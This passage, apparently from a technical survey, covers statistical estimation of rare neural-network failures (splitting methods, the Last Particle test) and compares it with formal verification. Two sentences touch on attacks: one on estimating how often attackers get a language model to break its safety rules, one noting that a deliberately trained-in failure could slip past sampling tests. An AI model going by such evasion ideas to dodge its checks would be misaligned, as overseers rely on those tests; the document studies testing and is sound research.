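None of these methods uses the fact that some inputs are close to each other. The Wasserstein distance does. It is the average distance by which one must move inputs drawn from T to turn them into inputs from U, using the cheapest plan. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prefer it to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be infinite even when two distributions produce the same samples with high probability. They prove, under mild conditions, that the worst failure probability within a Wasserstein distance δ of T is

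T( { x : x is within distance ρ of a failing input } )

To find ρ, the tester imagines moving the inputs nearest to a failure into the failing set until the average movement reaches δ.

This bound works even if U produces inputs that T never does, but the tester must know how far typical inputs are from the nearest failure, which a count of passing draws doesn't provide. Similarly, *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that if nothing limits how fast the loss can change between neighbouring inputs, moving inputs an arbitrarily small distance can change the risk by 1. A Wasserstein guarantee therefore depends on the kind of information that formal verifiers supply.

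Wang, Zhang and colleagues keep the disturbances inside the ball and look for the distribution that makes the network fail most often. They search among mixtures of Gaussian distributions, and a small auxiliary network can adapt the mixture to each image. The resulting estimate is more cautious than one based on uniform noise, but it is not a guarantee, because the search may miss the worst of these mixtures and the real distribution may not be one of them.

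### A linear score with 3,072 pixels

A classifier with a linear score, like the one in the first section, shows how differently two kinds of noise in the same ball can affect the answer. Its score is the sum of 3,072 pixel values. The ball has L-infinity radius r = 8/255, or about 0.0314. At the ball's centre, the score is 10 below the threshold at which the answer changes, so the classifier fails when the changes to the pixels add up to 10 or more.

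Suppose each pixel changes independently, uniformly between −r and r. Each change has a standard deviation of r/√3 = 0.0181. The sum of all 3072 changes has a standard deviation √3072 times as large, or about 1.0. Failure requires a sum ten standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so no feasible number of draws would produce a failure.

Now suppose the image becomes brighter or darker, so that every pixel changes by the same amount b, again uniform between −r and r. The sum is 3,072 · b, and the classifier fails when b is at least 10/3,072, or 0.83/255. This happens with probability (8 − 0.83)/16, or about 45%.

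An attacker would simply add 0.83/255 to every pixel. That is about a tenth of the radius.

Each pixel's change has the same distribution in both random cases, so histograms of the pixel changes would match, even though the failure rates differ by a factor of about 4 × 10²². The rates differ because a change in brightness moves the pixels together, so it does not cancel out across the image as independent changes do.

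That factor applies only to this classifier, and no finite M covers all classifiers. The images in which every pixel has changed by the same amount form a line through a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a line has no volume. Independent noise therefore has probability 0 of producing such an image, whereas a brightness shift always produces one. A network that failed only on this line would pass every test with independent noise but fail on every brightness shift it met in use.

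Mixing the two disturbances makes M finite but too large to be useful. If half of the range is a common shift and half is independent noise, M is 2³⁰⁷², and the classifier still fails about 40% of the time.

The total variation bound is much closer to the actual failure rate here. If 1% of real disturbances are brightness shifts and the rest are independent noise, the distance is 0.01 and the bound is 1%, while the actual failure rate is 0.45%. Under the Wasserstein bound, an average movement of only 0.0083/255, a hundredth of what the attacker needs, raises the worst-case failure rate from 10⁻²³ to about 1.3%, because the movement can be concentrated on a few images.

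A tester who thinks of brightness can easily solve the problem by making 10% of the test disturbances brightness shifts and 90% independent noise. M is then at most 10 for any real mixture of the two. The classifier would fail on about 4.5% of the test draws, so a hundred draws would almost certainly reveal the fault. Like testing a reactor protection system on rare demands, this remedy works only for conditions that somebody has thought of.

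### What it costs to check a match

A test may leave out a condition, such as a wet lens, that affects a share q of real inputs. By the same zero-failure calculation, ruling out a condition this common with 99% confidence takes about 4.6/q independent real inputs, none of which shows it. If q is one in a million, that is 4.6 million inputs.

If the network might fail every time the lens is wet, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million requires showing that wet lenses are at least that rare. To show this, the tester has to collect about as many real inputs as for a direct test, which runs the network on real inputs and counts its errors. But the tester doesn't need the correct answer for every input, as a direct test would, only a person or program that can recognise a wet lens.

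A better statistical test would not much reduce the number of real inputs needed. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), telling two fully known distributions apart with an error below one in ten takes roughly one divided by their squared Hellinger distance (2h² in the notation above) samples. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) extends this to cases where the two kinds of error have different limits. For a new condition that affects a share q of inputs, the number of samples needed is about 1/q. So even a tester who knows exactly what to look for needs about a million real inputs to detect a condition that affects one in a million.

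Showing that two distributions match is much harder when the tester cannot name the possible differences. Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that this is essentially impossible for continuous distributions without further assumptions. Any procedure whose upper bound on the total variation distance is correct at least 99% of the time for all distributions must return the useless value 1 at least 99% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical. Samples from continuous distributions never repeat a value, so the data cannot rule out that the two distributions have no inputs in common. The result holds even in one dimension and for any sample size. Finding a difference is far easier, because it is enough to show a clear gap between how often any one chosen event occurs under each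 distribution.

Digital images are discrete, since each number in them has only 256 possible values. But Hore and Barber note that with K possible inputs, even telling identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of K^(2/3) samples in the worst case. For images of 3,072 numbers, K^(2/3) has more than 4,900 digits.

Assuming that the densities are smooth removes the impossibility but leaves a heavy cost. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, show that with m samples in d dimensions, the smallest detectable difference between two densities shrinks in proportion to

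m^( −2s / (4s + d) )

where s measures their smoothness and the difference is the L2 distance between them. With s = 1 and 3,072 dimensions, halving the detectable difference takes 2¹⁵³⁸ times as many samples. Part of the reason is that nearly all the samples lie close to the edges of the space and leave the interior empty. An empty region is not itself a great danger to a failure-rate bound, since a region chosen in advance that contains none of m real inputs has a probability below about 4.6/m at 99% confidence. The difficulty is with differences spread over a vast number of regions, each with too few samples to compare.

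Hore and Barber propose measuring the distance between the two distributions after blurring both with the same random noise. They construct upper bounds on this blurred distance that hold without any assumptions. A small blurred distance would protect a system that adds this noise to its inputs before classifying them, but a network that receives the raw inputs could still respond to details that the blur hides.

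The method still needs large samples. In the basic version of the bound, allowing for sampling error alone takes at least 23,000 real inputs to certify a blurred distance of 0.01 at 99% confidence, and 2.3 trillion to certify a distance of one in a million. The method also becomes uninformative when the number of dimensions is much larger than the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 15 for 4.6 million inputs. In that case, a slight blur leaves the bound close to 1, and a strong blur makes any two distributions look alike.

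The problem is easier if both distributions vary in only a few directions. Hore and Barber show that the blurred distance then depends on the number of those directions instead of the number of pixels, and Arias-Castro and colleagues adapt their test to similar cases. Changes in lighting or camera angle may fit this description, but independent sensor noise does not, because it varies in as many directions as there are pixels.

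## Estimating very rare failures by simulation

Plain Monte Carlo is impractical for very small violation probabilities because its estimate stays at zero until a draw fails. Estimating a violation probability v to within about 10% takes roughly 100 failures, and so about 100/v draws, which is ten million for v = 10⁻⁵ and a trillion for v = 10⁻¹⁰.

Splitting methods get around this by using the score s(x), which measures how close an input is to failing, and not only whether it fails. The tester chooses a rising series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … that ends at zero, where failure begins, and writes v as a product:

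v = P( s ≥ L₁ ) · P( s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁ ) · … · P( s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1) )

A probability of 10⁻¹⁰ is the product of ten factors of 0.1, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate each factor. Kahn and Harris used this idea in 1951 to estimate how many particles pass through a barrier. Structural engineers have used a version called subset simulation for over two decades.

### Adaptive multi-level splitting

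Webb and colleagues brought the method to neural networks. Their algorithm, adaptive multi-level splitting, chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw N inputs from the perturbation distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the lowest score in the top tenth, or at zero if that score is positive.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the share of inputs at or above the level.
4. Discard the inputs below the level and refill the set to N by copying survivors at random.
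5. Move every input M times at random, never letting its score fall below the level, so that the copies spread out.
6. Return to step 2, and stop once the level is zero.

The moves in step 5 follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Each move proposes a nearby input x′, drawn from a distribution g(x′ | x). If x′ scores below the level, the input stays at x. Otherwise it moves to x′ with probability

min( 1, [ p(x′) · g(x | x′) ] / [ p(x) · g(x′ | x) ] )

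With uniform noise and symmetric proposals, the program accepts every proposal that lies inside the ball and above the level. After enough moves, the inputs behave like a fresh sample from the part of the ball above the level. The program adjusts each input's step size to target an acceptance rate of about 23%.

The linear classifier from the previous section, which fails when the changes to its 3,072 pixels add up to 10 or more, shows the arithmetic. Under independent uniform noise, v is about 10⁻²³. If the algorithm keeps a tenth of the samples each time, the levels rise roughly as follows:

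| Level | Sum of pixel changes | Probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 9.3 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 23 | 10 | 10⁻²³ |

Of 10,000 initial draws, about 1,000 have a sum above 1.3. The algorithm copies and moves these until it again has 10,000, of which about 1,000 have a sum above 2.3, and so on. With 1,000 moves per level, the whole run takes about 230 million network calls. If the moves worked perfectly, the estimate would have a relative error of about 14%. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 5 × 10²⁴ draws to match that. The advantage is much smaller for less rare failures. At v = 10⁻⁶, the same settings take 60 million calls, a third of what plain Monte Carlo needs for equal accuracy.

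If v is exactly zero, no input ever fails, so the levels keep rising towards the highest score in the ball and the algorithm would never stop. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it and return zero when the running estimate, which can only shrink, falls below a threshold P_min, so a result of zero does not prove that v is zero. In one experiment they set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which takes 109 levels to reach.

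In theory the estimate is correct on average if the inputs at each level are a perfect sample and the score varies continuously, but neither condition is guaranteed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation to rare outputs of language models. Its method rounds each sampled point to the nearest word fragments, so the score is constant over whole regions. Many samples therefore tie, so no level can separate the best tenth.

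### Checks against plain Monte Carlo

Where failures are common enough, the tester can compare splitting with plain sampling. Webb and colleagues did this for networks of increasing size:

| Network | Plain draws | Time, plain | Time, splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detector with six inputs | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Small networks for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs | 5 billion | 20 minutes | A few minutes |
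| DenseNet for CIFAR-100, with 2 million weights | 5 million | 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

On the collision detector, keeping a tenth of the samples gave less biased estimates than keeping a quarter or a half. Varying the number of samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference.

For the image networks, the splitting estimates closely matched those from plain Monte Carlo at the radii where it was feasible. Accuracy depended most on the number of moves per level. On MNIST, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many pixel values, required more. The DenseNet test used only 300 samples per level because no more fit in memory at once.

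These checks do not cover the very small probabilities that the method is meant to estimate. At a violation probability of one in a million, five million plain draws produce about five failures, too few for a precise comparison. For smaller probabilities, the evidence is that the estimates stabilize as the number of moves grows and that 30 repeated runs give nearly the same answer. This evidence is weaker because every run starts from ordinary noisy copies, and all of them may miss the same failures.

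Webb and colleagues also used splitting to measure the violation probability around each of 50 images while a digit network was being trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). Training improved robustness at a radius of 0.2, but at 0.3 robustness began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data, a difference that a test at a single radius would have missed.

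Running the splitting algorithm on every image in a large test is slow. In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) run it on only some of the images and use the results to correct a faster estimate. For each image, they draw 200 noisy copies, fit a normal distribution to the scores and calculate how much of it lies above zero. They then adjust this figure for the remaining images, using a regression fitted to those that also went through splitting. The combined method covered 800 computer-generated handwritten characters in just under two hours, while splitting alone covered 70 in about two hours. The combined method estimated that 86.4% of characters had v below 10⁻¹⁰, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points over 30 repetitions. Splitting alone gave 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

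The smaller spread does not prove greater accuracy, because any error in the splitting results carries over into the regression. Li and colleagues used only ten moves per level on images the same size as MNIST digits, while Webb and colleagues needed 250 for MNIST. A normal curve fitted to 200 draws is also unreliable for estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to a point almost eight standard deviations from the mean.

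### The Last Particle method

Tit and colleagues use a variant that discards one sample at a time and has a stated error rate. It keeps N inputs, called particles. At each step it removes the particle with the lowest score and takes that score as the new level. It then copies one of the remaining particles and moves the copy at random t times, keeping its score above the level. The network fails the test if the level rises above zero within m steps, and passes otherwise.

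The number of steps m follows from a property that holds for every network whose score varies continuously. Define

Λ(L) = −ln P( s(X) > L )

For a random input X, the value Λ(s(X)) has an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever the network computes. The smallest of N independent values like this is also exponential, with mean 1/N. After the worst particle is replaced with a fresh one above its level, the amounts by which the N values exceed that level are again independent and exponential with mean 1. Each step therefore adds another independent exponential amount with mean 1/N, and after k steps Λ(L_k) has a Gamma distribution with shape k and rate N.

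A network with violation probability v passes if Λ(L_m) is still below −ln v. The tester wants this to happen with probability at most δ when v equals the critical probability v꜀, and so chooses the smallest m for which

P( Gamma(m, N) < −ln v꜀ ) ≤ δ

With two particles and v꜀ = 10⁻¹⁰, the simulation takes about 46 steps on average to reach a failure if the network's failure probability is exactly v꜀. If the test allows 64 steps, such a network has a 1% chance of passing. At 40 network calls per step, the test takes about 2,560 calls, while plain sampling needs 46 billion draws. Lowering v꜀ to 10⁻³⁰ raises the number of steps only to 167.

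With two particles, the test takes few steps but is strict. A network with v = 10⁻¹⁴ passes only about half the time, although its violation probability is 10,000 times below the limit. To pass 99% of the time, a network needs a v of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ or lower. With 20 particles, v can be as high as 5 × 10⁻¹³, but the test takes 512 steps.

Two particles are also far too few to estimate v. For a network that fails the test, the program estimates v as (1 − 1/N)^(k−1), where k is the step at which the level passed zero. Under ideal sampling this estimate is correct on average, but only because a few runs give very high values. If v is 10⁻⁸, a typical run with two particles gives about 7 × 10⁻¹², more than a thousand times too low. An estimate within about 10% would take around 1,850 particles and 1.4 million calls.

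Tit and colleagues report that their method needs four orders of magnitude fewer calls than the earlier splitting algorithm, based on about 50 calls per step against about a million per level. But each of their steps reduces the remaining probability by much less than a factor of ten. After adjusting for this, their method needs closer to 4,000 times fewer calls. Part of this reduction comes from answering the easier question of whether v is below a limit.

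They tested two ImageNet classifiers with uniform noise, v꜀ = 10⁻¹⁵, two particles and 20 moves per step. Each classifier was tried on 100 images that it had classified correctly:

| Network | Radius | Time per image | Calls per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 20.8 s | 1,388 | 71% |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 14.5 s | 1,037 | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 33.9 s | 1,537 | 81% |
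| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 25.5 s | 1,160 | 59% |

Larger radii take less time because more images fail, which ends the run early. PROVERO, by comparison, needed hundreds of thousands of samples per image to check a bound of about 0.002 on networks of this kind. The calls for one image must run one after another, which makes poor use of graphics processors, so the published code handles several images in parallel.

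Even a violation probability of 10⁻¹⁵ gives only limited protection against a change in the noise. In the earlier example of Gaussian noise on 3,072 pixels, a brightness shift of 15% of the noise's standard deviation could raise that probability to 64%.

### Gradients, attacks and learned scores

Random moves are inefficient in many dimensions because most of them hardly change the score. For the linear classifier, a step along the gradient (the direction in which the score rises fastest) raises the score about 55 times as much as a typical random step of the same length changes it. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) therefore uses gradients in its estimator. Deep-learning software computes them quickly, but the estimator needs access to the network's internals. According to Zhao, it combines the gradients with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives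 each sample a random velocity and lets it travel under a force derived from the gradient. A single move can cover a long distance and still end at a point that the Metropolis–Hastings rule is likely to accept.

In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) run an adversarial attack, concentrate the sampling on the vulnerable region it finds, and reweight the results. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but acknowledge that the method depends on how good the attack is and cannot handle ImageNet. Zhao noted in 2025 that no benchmark existed for comparing such estimators.

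*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes the score itself. It trains an encoder that turns each input into a short list of numbers, and scores the input by how close this list is to those of known failures. On misclassified MNIST digits, its mean absolute error, measured against plain Monte Carlo estimates, was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation with a conventional score. *SCARCE* also estimates how often attackers get a language model to break its safety rules, a case with no obvious score. These estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. The method needs labelled examples of failures in advance, which a tester looking for very rare failures may not have.

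SCARCE comes with a bound that remains valid if the tester stops early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the running estimate is never more than 1/δ times the true probability. This limits false alarms, but it is of little use for certification, which requires a limit on how far the true probability can exceed the estimate. The assumption behind the bound even allows the estimate at each level to be too low on average.

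### Failure regions that the moves miss

All the splitting methods rely on the moves to spread the samples over all the inputs above the current level. If the failing inputs form several separate regions, the samples may all move towards one region and never reach the others.

Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, give an example with two standard Gaussian variables. The system fails if the first variable exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first condition accounts for 99% of the failure probability of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. Near the centre, however, the score improves faster as the second variable increases. In a typical run with 500 samples per level, all the samples have moved in that direction by the second level and stay there, so the final estimate misses the main failure region.

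Over 10,000 runs, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, but a single run was typically off by a factor of nearly 80. The average was accurate because a few estimates far above the true value offset many far below it, so its accuracy is little help to a tester who runs the simulation once.

Kanjilal and Bect propose dividing the space into bins by direction from the centre and giving each bin its own levels, so that no direction loses all its samples. The typical error fell to a factor of about three when the bins separated the two failure regions well, but stayed near a factor of 80 when the bins were badly placed. Placing them well requires some idea of where the failures are, and with 3,072 pixel values, splitting only by the sign of each value's change would create 2³⁰⁷² bins. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*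 (2025) addresses the same difficulty with importance sampling, which avoids the dependence between samples that random moves create.

Isolated failures in an image classifier could defeat the Last Particle test. Suppose the linear classifier also fails in a small, randomly placed region containing a millionth of the ball's probability. The score looks normal right up to the region's edge, so it doesn't guide the particles there. The test with v꜀ = 10⁻¹⁰ examines about 2,560 inputs, and the chance that any of them falls in the region is about 0.26%. The classifier therefore passes more than 99% of the time, even though its violation probability is 10,000 times the limit and the test's nominal error rate is 1%. A failure deliberately trained into a network might look like this.

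The Gamma law assumes that each replacement particle is a fresh random draw from everything above the level, but the replacement particles in this example are not drawn that way. Once only a hundred-thousandth of the ball's probability remains above the level, a tenth of fresh draws would land in the extra region, while a particle produced by 40 small moves from an existing one almost never lands there.

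Tit and colleagues prove that the levels approach the Gamma law exponentially fast as the number of moves grows, provided the proposals reach every part of the space with some minimum density. But if only 10⁻¹⁰ of the ball's probability lies above the level, the method can need on the order of 10¹⁰ moves in the worst case, about as many as plain sampling takes. Whether it needs fewer in practice depends on whether the score rises steadily towards the failures. The success of gradient-based attacks suggests that it often does in real image classifiers, but neither Tit and colleagues nor Webb and colleagues verified that their moves reach every failure region of the networks they tested.

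Plain Monte Carlo doesn't depend on the shape of the failing set. It would find the extra region with 99% probability in 4.6 million draws. A tester can therefore run both methods and report both bounds. The bound from plain sampling holds wherever the failures lie, while the one from splitting is much smaller but holds only if the moves reach every failing region.

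## Sampling and formal verification compared

A formal verifier checks every input in a ball at once, so it cannot miss a failing region, and its result does not depend on a perturbation distribution. However, it needs access to the network's weights, and it may run for a very long time or stop without an answer.

### How verifiers work

Most verifiers handle networks of linear layers and ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero.

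Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 0.5). Its score is s = a − 2b − 0.6, and it fails if s reaches zero. The highest score is −0.1, at x = 0.5, so the network never fails. Verifiers can try to prove this in several ways:

- **Interval arithmetic** bounds each unit separately. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, s is at most 0.4. This proves nothing, because no single x gives both a = 1 and b = 0.
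- **Linear bound propagation** keeps track of how each unit depends on x by enclosing it between straight lines. Here a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≥ (x − 0.5)/4, which together give s ≤ 0.15. This bound is closer, but still above zero.
- **Branch and bound** splits the problem at a ReLU unit and bounds each part again. If x is negative, a is zero and s is at most −0.6. If x is zero or more, a equals x exactly and the line b ≥ (x − 0.5)/2 gives s ≤ −0.1. Both bounds are negative, which completes the proof.
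- **Constraint solving** writes the network as linear equations with an either-or choice for each ReLU unit, and asks a solver for an input with s ≥ 0. If none exists, the property holds.

Interval arithmetic and linear bound propagation are sound but incomplete, meaning that they may fail to certify a robust network. Branch and bound and constraint solving are complete for ReLU networks, given enough time. In the worst case they must examine every combination of ReLU states, and 50 undecided units allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. As Tit and colleagues note, the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on all networks. Complete verifiers succeed in practice because good bounds determine the state of most units in advance.

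### Size and speed in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest contest between verifiers, in which 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 cases. The 2025 contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors and has won every year since 2021. Two researchers built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool.

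The benchmarks vary widely in size:

| Benchmark | Input numbers | Network weights | Cases | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 3,072 | About 70,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
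| VGG-16, a large image classifier | About 150,000 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

The organisers set these tasks, and a tool may leave many of them undecided. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites results from 2021 in which the best verifiers needed up to five minutes per case to settle 80% of the cases for a small residual network. More time may not help much. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that in the 2025 contest, α,β-CROWN solved the vast majority of the cases it could solve within five minutes.

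Several of the competing tools also use sampling. NNV first runs random simulations to look for a failing input and attempts a proof only if it finds none. For large networks it can fall back on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox relies entirely on sampling and optimisation, and its developer acknowledges that its "holds" verdicts are unsound.

A verifier's proof also depends on how it handles arithmetic. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but networks round them. Le and Cao cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors on which verification tools gave wrong verdicts 3% of the time. The competition discourages wrong verdicts by deducting 150 points for each and awarding only 10 for a right one.

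### The same properties tested both ways

Webb and colleagues tested their splitting algorithm on the six-input collision detector mentioned earlier, which predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that, of 500 properties of the detector, 172 had failing inputs and 328 had none. Splitting, with 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves per level, gave the right answer on all 500. Plain Monte Carlo, with 10 billion draws per property, missed the failures in 8 of the 172. That many draws have an even chance of missing a violation with probability 7 × 10⁻¹¹, so most of the eight probably had violation probabilities near or below that.

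When splitting reports that failures exist, the result is as certain as a verifier's, because it has found a failing input that anyone can check. A report that none exist is weaker evidence. If the 172 properties count as a random sample of similar ones, finding failures for all of them shows with 95% confidence that splitting misses fewer than 1.7% of such properties. This bound applies to small networks with few inputs, where random moves can easily explore the whole region.

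Tit and colleagues ran a similar test on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. They tested five properties per network, or 225 cases in total, and compared the Last Particle test with ERAN, a verifier that combined linear bounds with a complete solver. The Last Particle test used two particles, 40 moves per step and a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. ERAN was limited to ten minutes per case.

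| ERAN's result | Last Particle certified | Last Particle rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 107 | 0 |
| Not certified | 9 | 103 |
| Solver error ("infeasible") | 1 | 4 |
| Out of time | 1 | 0 |

Last Particle was faster on four of the five properties. Its four rejections after solver errors are useful because each comes with a failing input. The nine cases that it certified and ERAN did not are more troubling. Tit and colleagues count them as false positives and attribute them to a critical probability that was still too high. If that is right, failing inputs exist but make up less than 10⁻⁵⁰ of the region.

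Failing regions this small seem implausible. With uniform sampling over five inputs, a failing region with the same shape as the whole sampled region would be only 10⁻¹⁰ times as wide in each direction. Ordinary 32-bit numbers are typically spaced hundreds of times further apart than that, so such a region would usually contain no input that can be represented in 32 bits. A long, thin region might contain some, but finding nine such regions in 225 cases would be surprising.

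More likely, the particles missed larger failing regions. At a 1% error level, the test examines only about 10,700 inputs per case, and its guarantee assumes that the particles move far more thoroughly than 40 small steps allow. Ten repeated runs gave identical decisions, but all ten may have missed the same regions. If all 112 cases that ERAN declined to certify contain real failures, Last Particle missed 8% of them. Webb and colleagues missed none of their 172, but used about 10 million network calls per level.

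Some of the nine may instead be errors by ERAN. A solver that works with rounded numbers can return a "failing" input whose score is just below zero. Ladner and colleagues changed the competition rules for such borderline cases in 2026. A counterexample that meets the failure condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns points but can no longer overrule another tool's proof. Running ERAN's failing inputs through the networks and measuring the failing region around each would show which explanation is right.

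### Robustness between two bounds

For larger networks, the comparison is usually with an incomplete verifier, so neither method gives the true answer. Tit and colleagues tested four networks for handwritten digits with DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, and with Last Particle at a critical probability of 10⁻³⁵:

| L-infinity radius | DeepPoly certified | Last Particle certified | Time, DeepPoly | Time, Last Particle |
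|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% | 5.7 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% | 8.1 s | 1.0 s |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% | 8.8 s | 1.0 s |

At radius 0.1, between 22% and 85% of images have worst-case robustness. DeepPoly is sound, so the 22% it verified are robust, and Last Particle found a failing input for each image in another 15%. The remaining 63% may include robust images that DeepPoly could not verify because its bounds were too loose, images with failures rarer than 10⁻³⁵, and images with more common failures that the particles missed.

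Very rare failures could account for much of the gap. Suppose the score depends equally on each of the 784 pixels, as in the earlier linear example. A violation probability of 10⁻³⁵ then corresponds to a score change about 12 standard deviations from the mean, while an attacker who uses the full radius can change the score by 48 standard deviations. The attacker needs only about a quarter of the radius to change it by 12, so in this model, passing Last Particle's test at radius 0.1 is equivalent to worst-case robustness at about 0.025. At that smaller radius, DeepPoly would certify between 62% and 82% of images, not far below Last Particle's 85% at radius 0.1. Real networks weight pixels unequally, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the gap could be this wide even if the sampler missed nothing.

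Webb and colleagues made a similar comparison with Wong and Kolter's certificates. Wong and Kolter enclose all the outputs that inputs in a ball can produce within a convex region, then check whether that region contains a wrong answer. For the digit network they followed through robust training, Webb and colleagues compared the share of the 50 images that had a certificate with the share for which splitting found no failures down to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The true share of robust images again lies between the two. Splitting worked throughout training at every radius they tried, but the certificates needed so much memory that they could compute them only at a radius of 0.1, and only after 32 passes of robust training had made the network easier to analyse.

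Webb and colleagues argue that their upper bound is meaningful in itself, as the share of images for which failures are rarer than a chosen limit. The certified share depends on both the network's robustness and the looseness of the verification method, but it is the only one of the two that offers protection against an attacker.

### Bounding the violation probability by analysis

Some methods use a verifier's bounds to calculate the violation probability. They still need a perturbation distribution, but they replace some or all of the sampling with analysis of the network.

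Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from linear bound propagation. Let g(x) be the margin by which the correct class beats one particular wrong class. The verifier supplies a linear function that is never above g anywhere in the ball:

g(x) ≥ A · x + d

The wrong class can win only where this function is zero or less, and the probability of that is much easier to bound. If the changes to the numbers are independent, symmetric and at most r, Hoeffding's inequality gives

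P( the wrong class wins ) ≤ exp( −μ² / ( 2r² Σ Aᵢ² ) )

where μ is the value of the linear function at the centre and must be positive. The calculation takes almost no time once the verifier has run. Adding the bounds for all the wrong classes gives a bound on the violation probability.

Weng and colleagues looked for the largest radius at which this bound is at most 0.01%, and compared it with the radius that the same verifier could certify for the worst case. The remaining 99.99%, which they call a confidence level, is a probability over the noise, since the method draws no samples. With the better of two bounding methods, the radius was 79% larger than the worst-case radius for a tiny digit network, 34% larger for a digit network with four layers of 1,024 units, and 11% larger for a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network.

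These gains are small compared with what random noise should allow. If the CIFAR-10 network were linear and weighted all its inputs equally, the radius would grow about 13-fold. The linear bounds prevent such growth because they must hold over the whole ball and become looser as the ball grows. For the seven-layer network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the radius only from 0.00209 to 0.00210.

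PROVEN also covers Gaussian noise, including noise correlated between pixels, such as a common change in brightness. But Gaussian noise can move an image outside the ball in which the linear bounds hold. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the ball's radius, so that 99.7% of the changes to any single pixel stay within the radius. With independent noise on 784 pixels, only about 12% of the noisy images lie inside the ball, so the Gaussian results are approximations, not strict bounds.

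A single linear bound is often too loose, and branch and bound can tighten it. PV, a method that Boetius, Leue and Sutter published in 2025, divides the input region into smaller boxes. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split the ReLU units instead:

1. BaB-prob computes linear bounds for the whole region and derives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a correct answer.
2. It chooses a ReLU unit that may be on or off and creates one branch for each case.
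3. For each branch, it computes new linear bounds and uses them to bound the probability that the input belongs to the branch and the answer is correct.
4. It adds up the bounds over all branches. If the total lower bound reaches the required probability, the network passes. If the total upper bound is below it, the network fails.
5. Otherwise it splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds and repeats the calculation.

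With exact probabilities, this procedure is sound and complete for ReLU networks. Wang and Tsiotras tested whether networks keep the right answer with a probability of at least 95% under slight Gaussian noise, with a limit of 120 seconds per case. The table gives the share of cases that each method settled, taking the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

| Benchmark | Input numbers | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
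|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classifier | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 to 3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

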